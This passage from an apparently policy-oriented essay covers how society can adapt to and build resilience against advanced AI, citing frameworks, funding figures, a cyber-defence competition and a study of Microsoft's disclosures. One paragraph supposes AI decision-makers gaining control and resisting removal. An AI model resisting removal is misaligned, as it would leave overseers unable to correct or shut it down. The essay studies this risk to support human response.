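| None | 6 months |
| Brings it forward by 4 months | 10 months |
| Brings it forward by 9 months | 15 months |

The programme helps only if it speeds up defence more than attack. This is a good reason to prefer, as Buterin does, technologies that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") over those that go after attackers, since an air filter can't be used to infect anyone. Software that finds security holes can help either side, but its developer can favour defenders by giving them access first.

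Success should therefore mean less exposure, or less harm at a given level of AI capability. The number of tools and the money spent on them are poor measures of it. A forecasting system, for example, can affect the order of changes only if people use it, and it succeeds if officials make better decisions with it than without it.

### Building resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar standard. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They think society will need more adaptation as controlling developers becomes harder. Training GPT-3 in 2020 was estimated to cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

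People can intervene at three points. If a criminal plans to use AI-written emails to break into an arms manufacturer's systems, the company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train employees to recognise such emails (defence), and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Governments could restrict automation in important roles until systems prove trustworthy, require people to review major decisions, and remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. Removal works only if the AI can't resist it. Adaptation is therefore more promising as a way to keep society able to respond before dangerous AI gains a decisive advantage than as a way to recover afterwards.

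Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. Knowing what to do isn't enough. For example, society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. Many of its examples, such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups, come from responses to older dangers. A measure can also fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because employees couldn't get to work.

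The report lists several recent funding commitments.

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| AISI | Up to £4 million | Grants for protecting societal systems |

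The largest commitment is a poor measure of spending on resilience, because it also covers other causes. The other commitments are tiny beside the $500 billion over four years pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. At that rate, Stargate would spend the total of AISI's grants in less than half an hour. By comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

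Computer security has produced some of the clearest results. In the final of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Automated defence can therefore be cheap, but these results aren't evidence that hospitals or power companies have become safer.

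*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as preparation for those from later generations of models. This is sensible for hacking, where the next threat may resemble the last. The document also acknowledges that unknown incidents are difficult to prepare for.

### Measuring a society's capacity

Governments need a way to measure whether any of this is working. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the conditions that make a society vulnerable, its ability to cope immediately after a shock, and its longer-term ability to adapt. For cyberattacks, the indicators could include how heavily a country relies on digital services, how many security specialists it has, and how widely its organisations follow good security standards.

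A trial of the framework on Australia found several possible improvements, such as larger emergency medical stockpiles. But it could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of its sources were rankings, which can show only that one country does better than another.

Rankings can also badly mispredict how countries will fare in a crisis. Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world and South Korea ninth. Yet by the end of 2020, Covid had killed around 350,000 Americans, nearly 400 times as many people as in South Korea. The index mostly measured things like laboratories and plans, which help only if leaders use them in time. An AI index could partly avoid this mistake by measuring how quickly officials respond to a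 simulated incident.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They looked for evidence on 16 indicators in 21 public Microsoft documents. The documents covered resilience best where it fitted the company's product strategy, as with security software and identity checks for agents. Coverage was weaker for commitments that could cost Microsoft money or invite blame, such as emergency shutdown obligations, compensation for people its agents harm, and disclosure of incidents. The study measured what Microsoft publishes, so it can't show what the company does in practice.

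Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that companies use to pass responsibility to everyone else. They found that Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses already shifts responsibility for safe deployment to its customers. A hospital that follows such guidance may become more resilient, but it has to pay for the extra staff, backups and drills.
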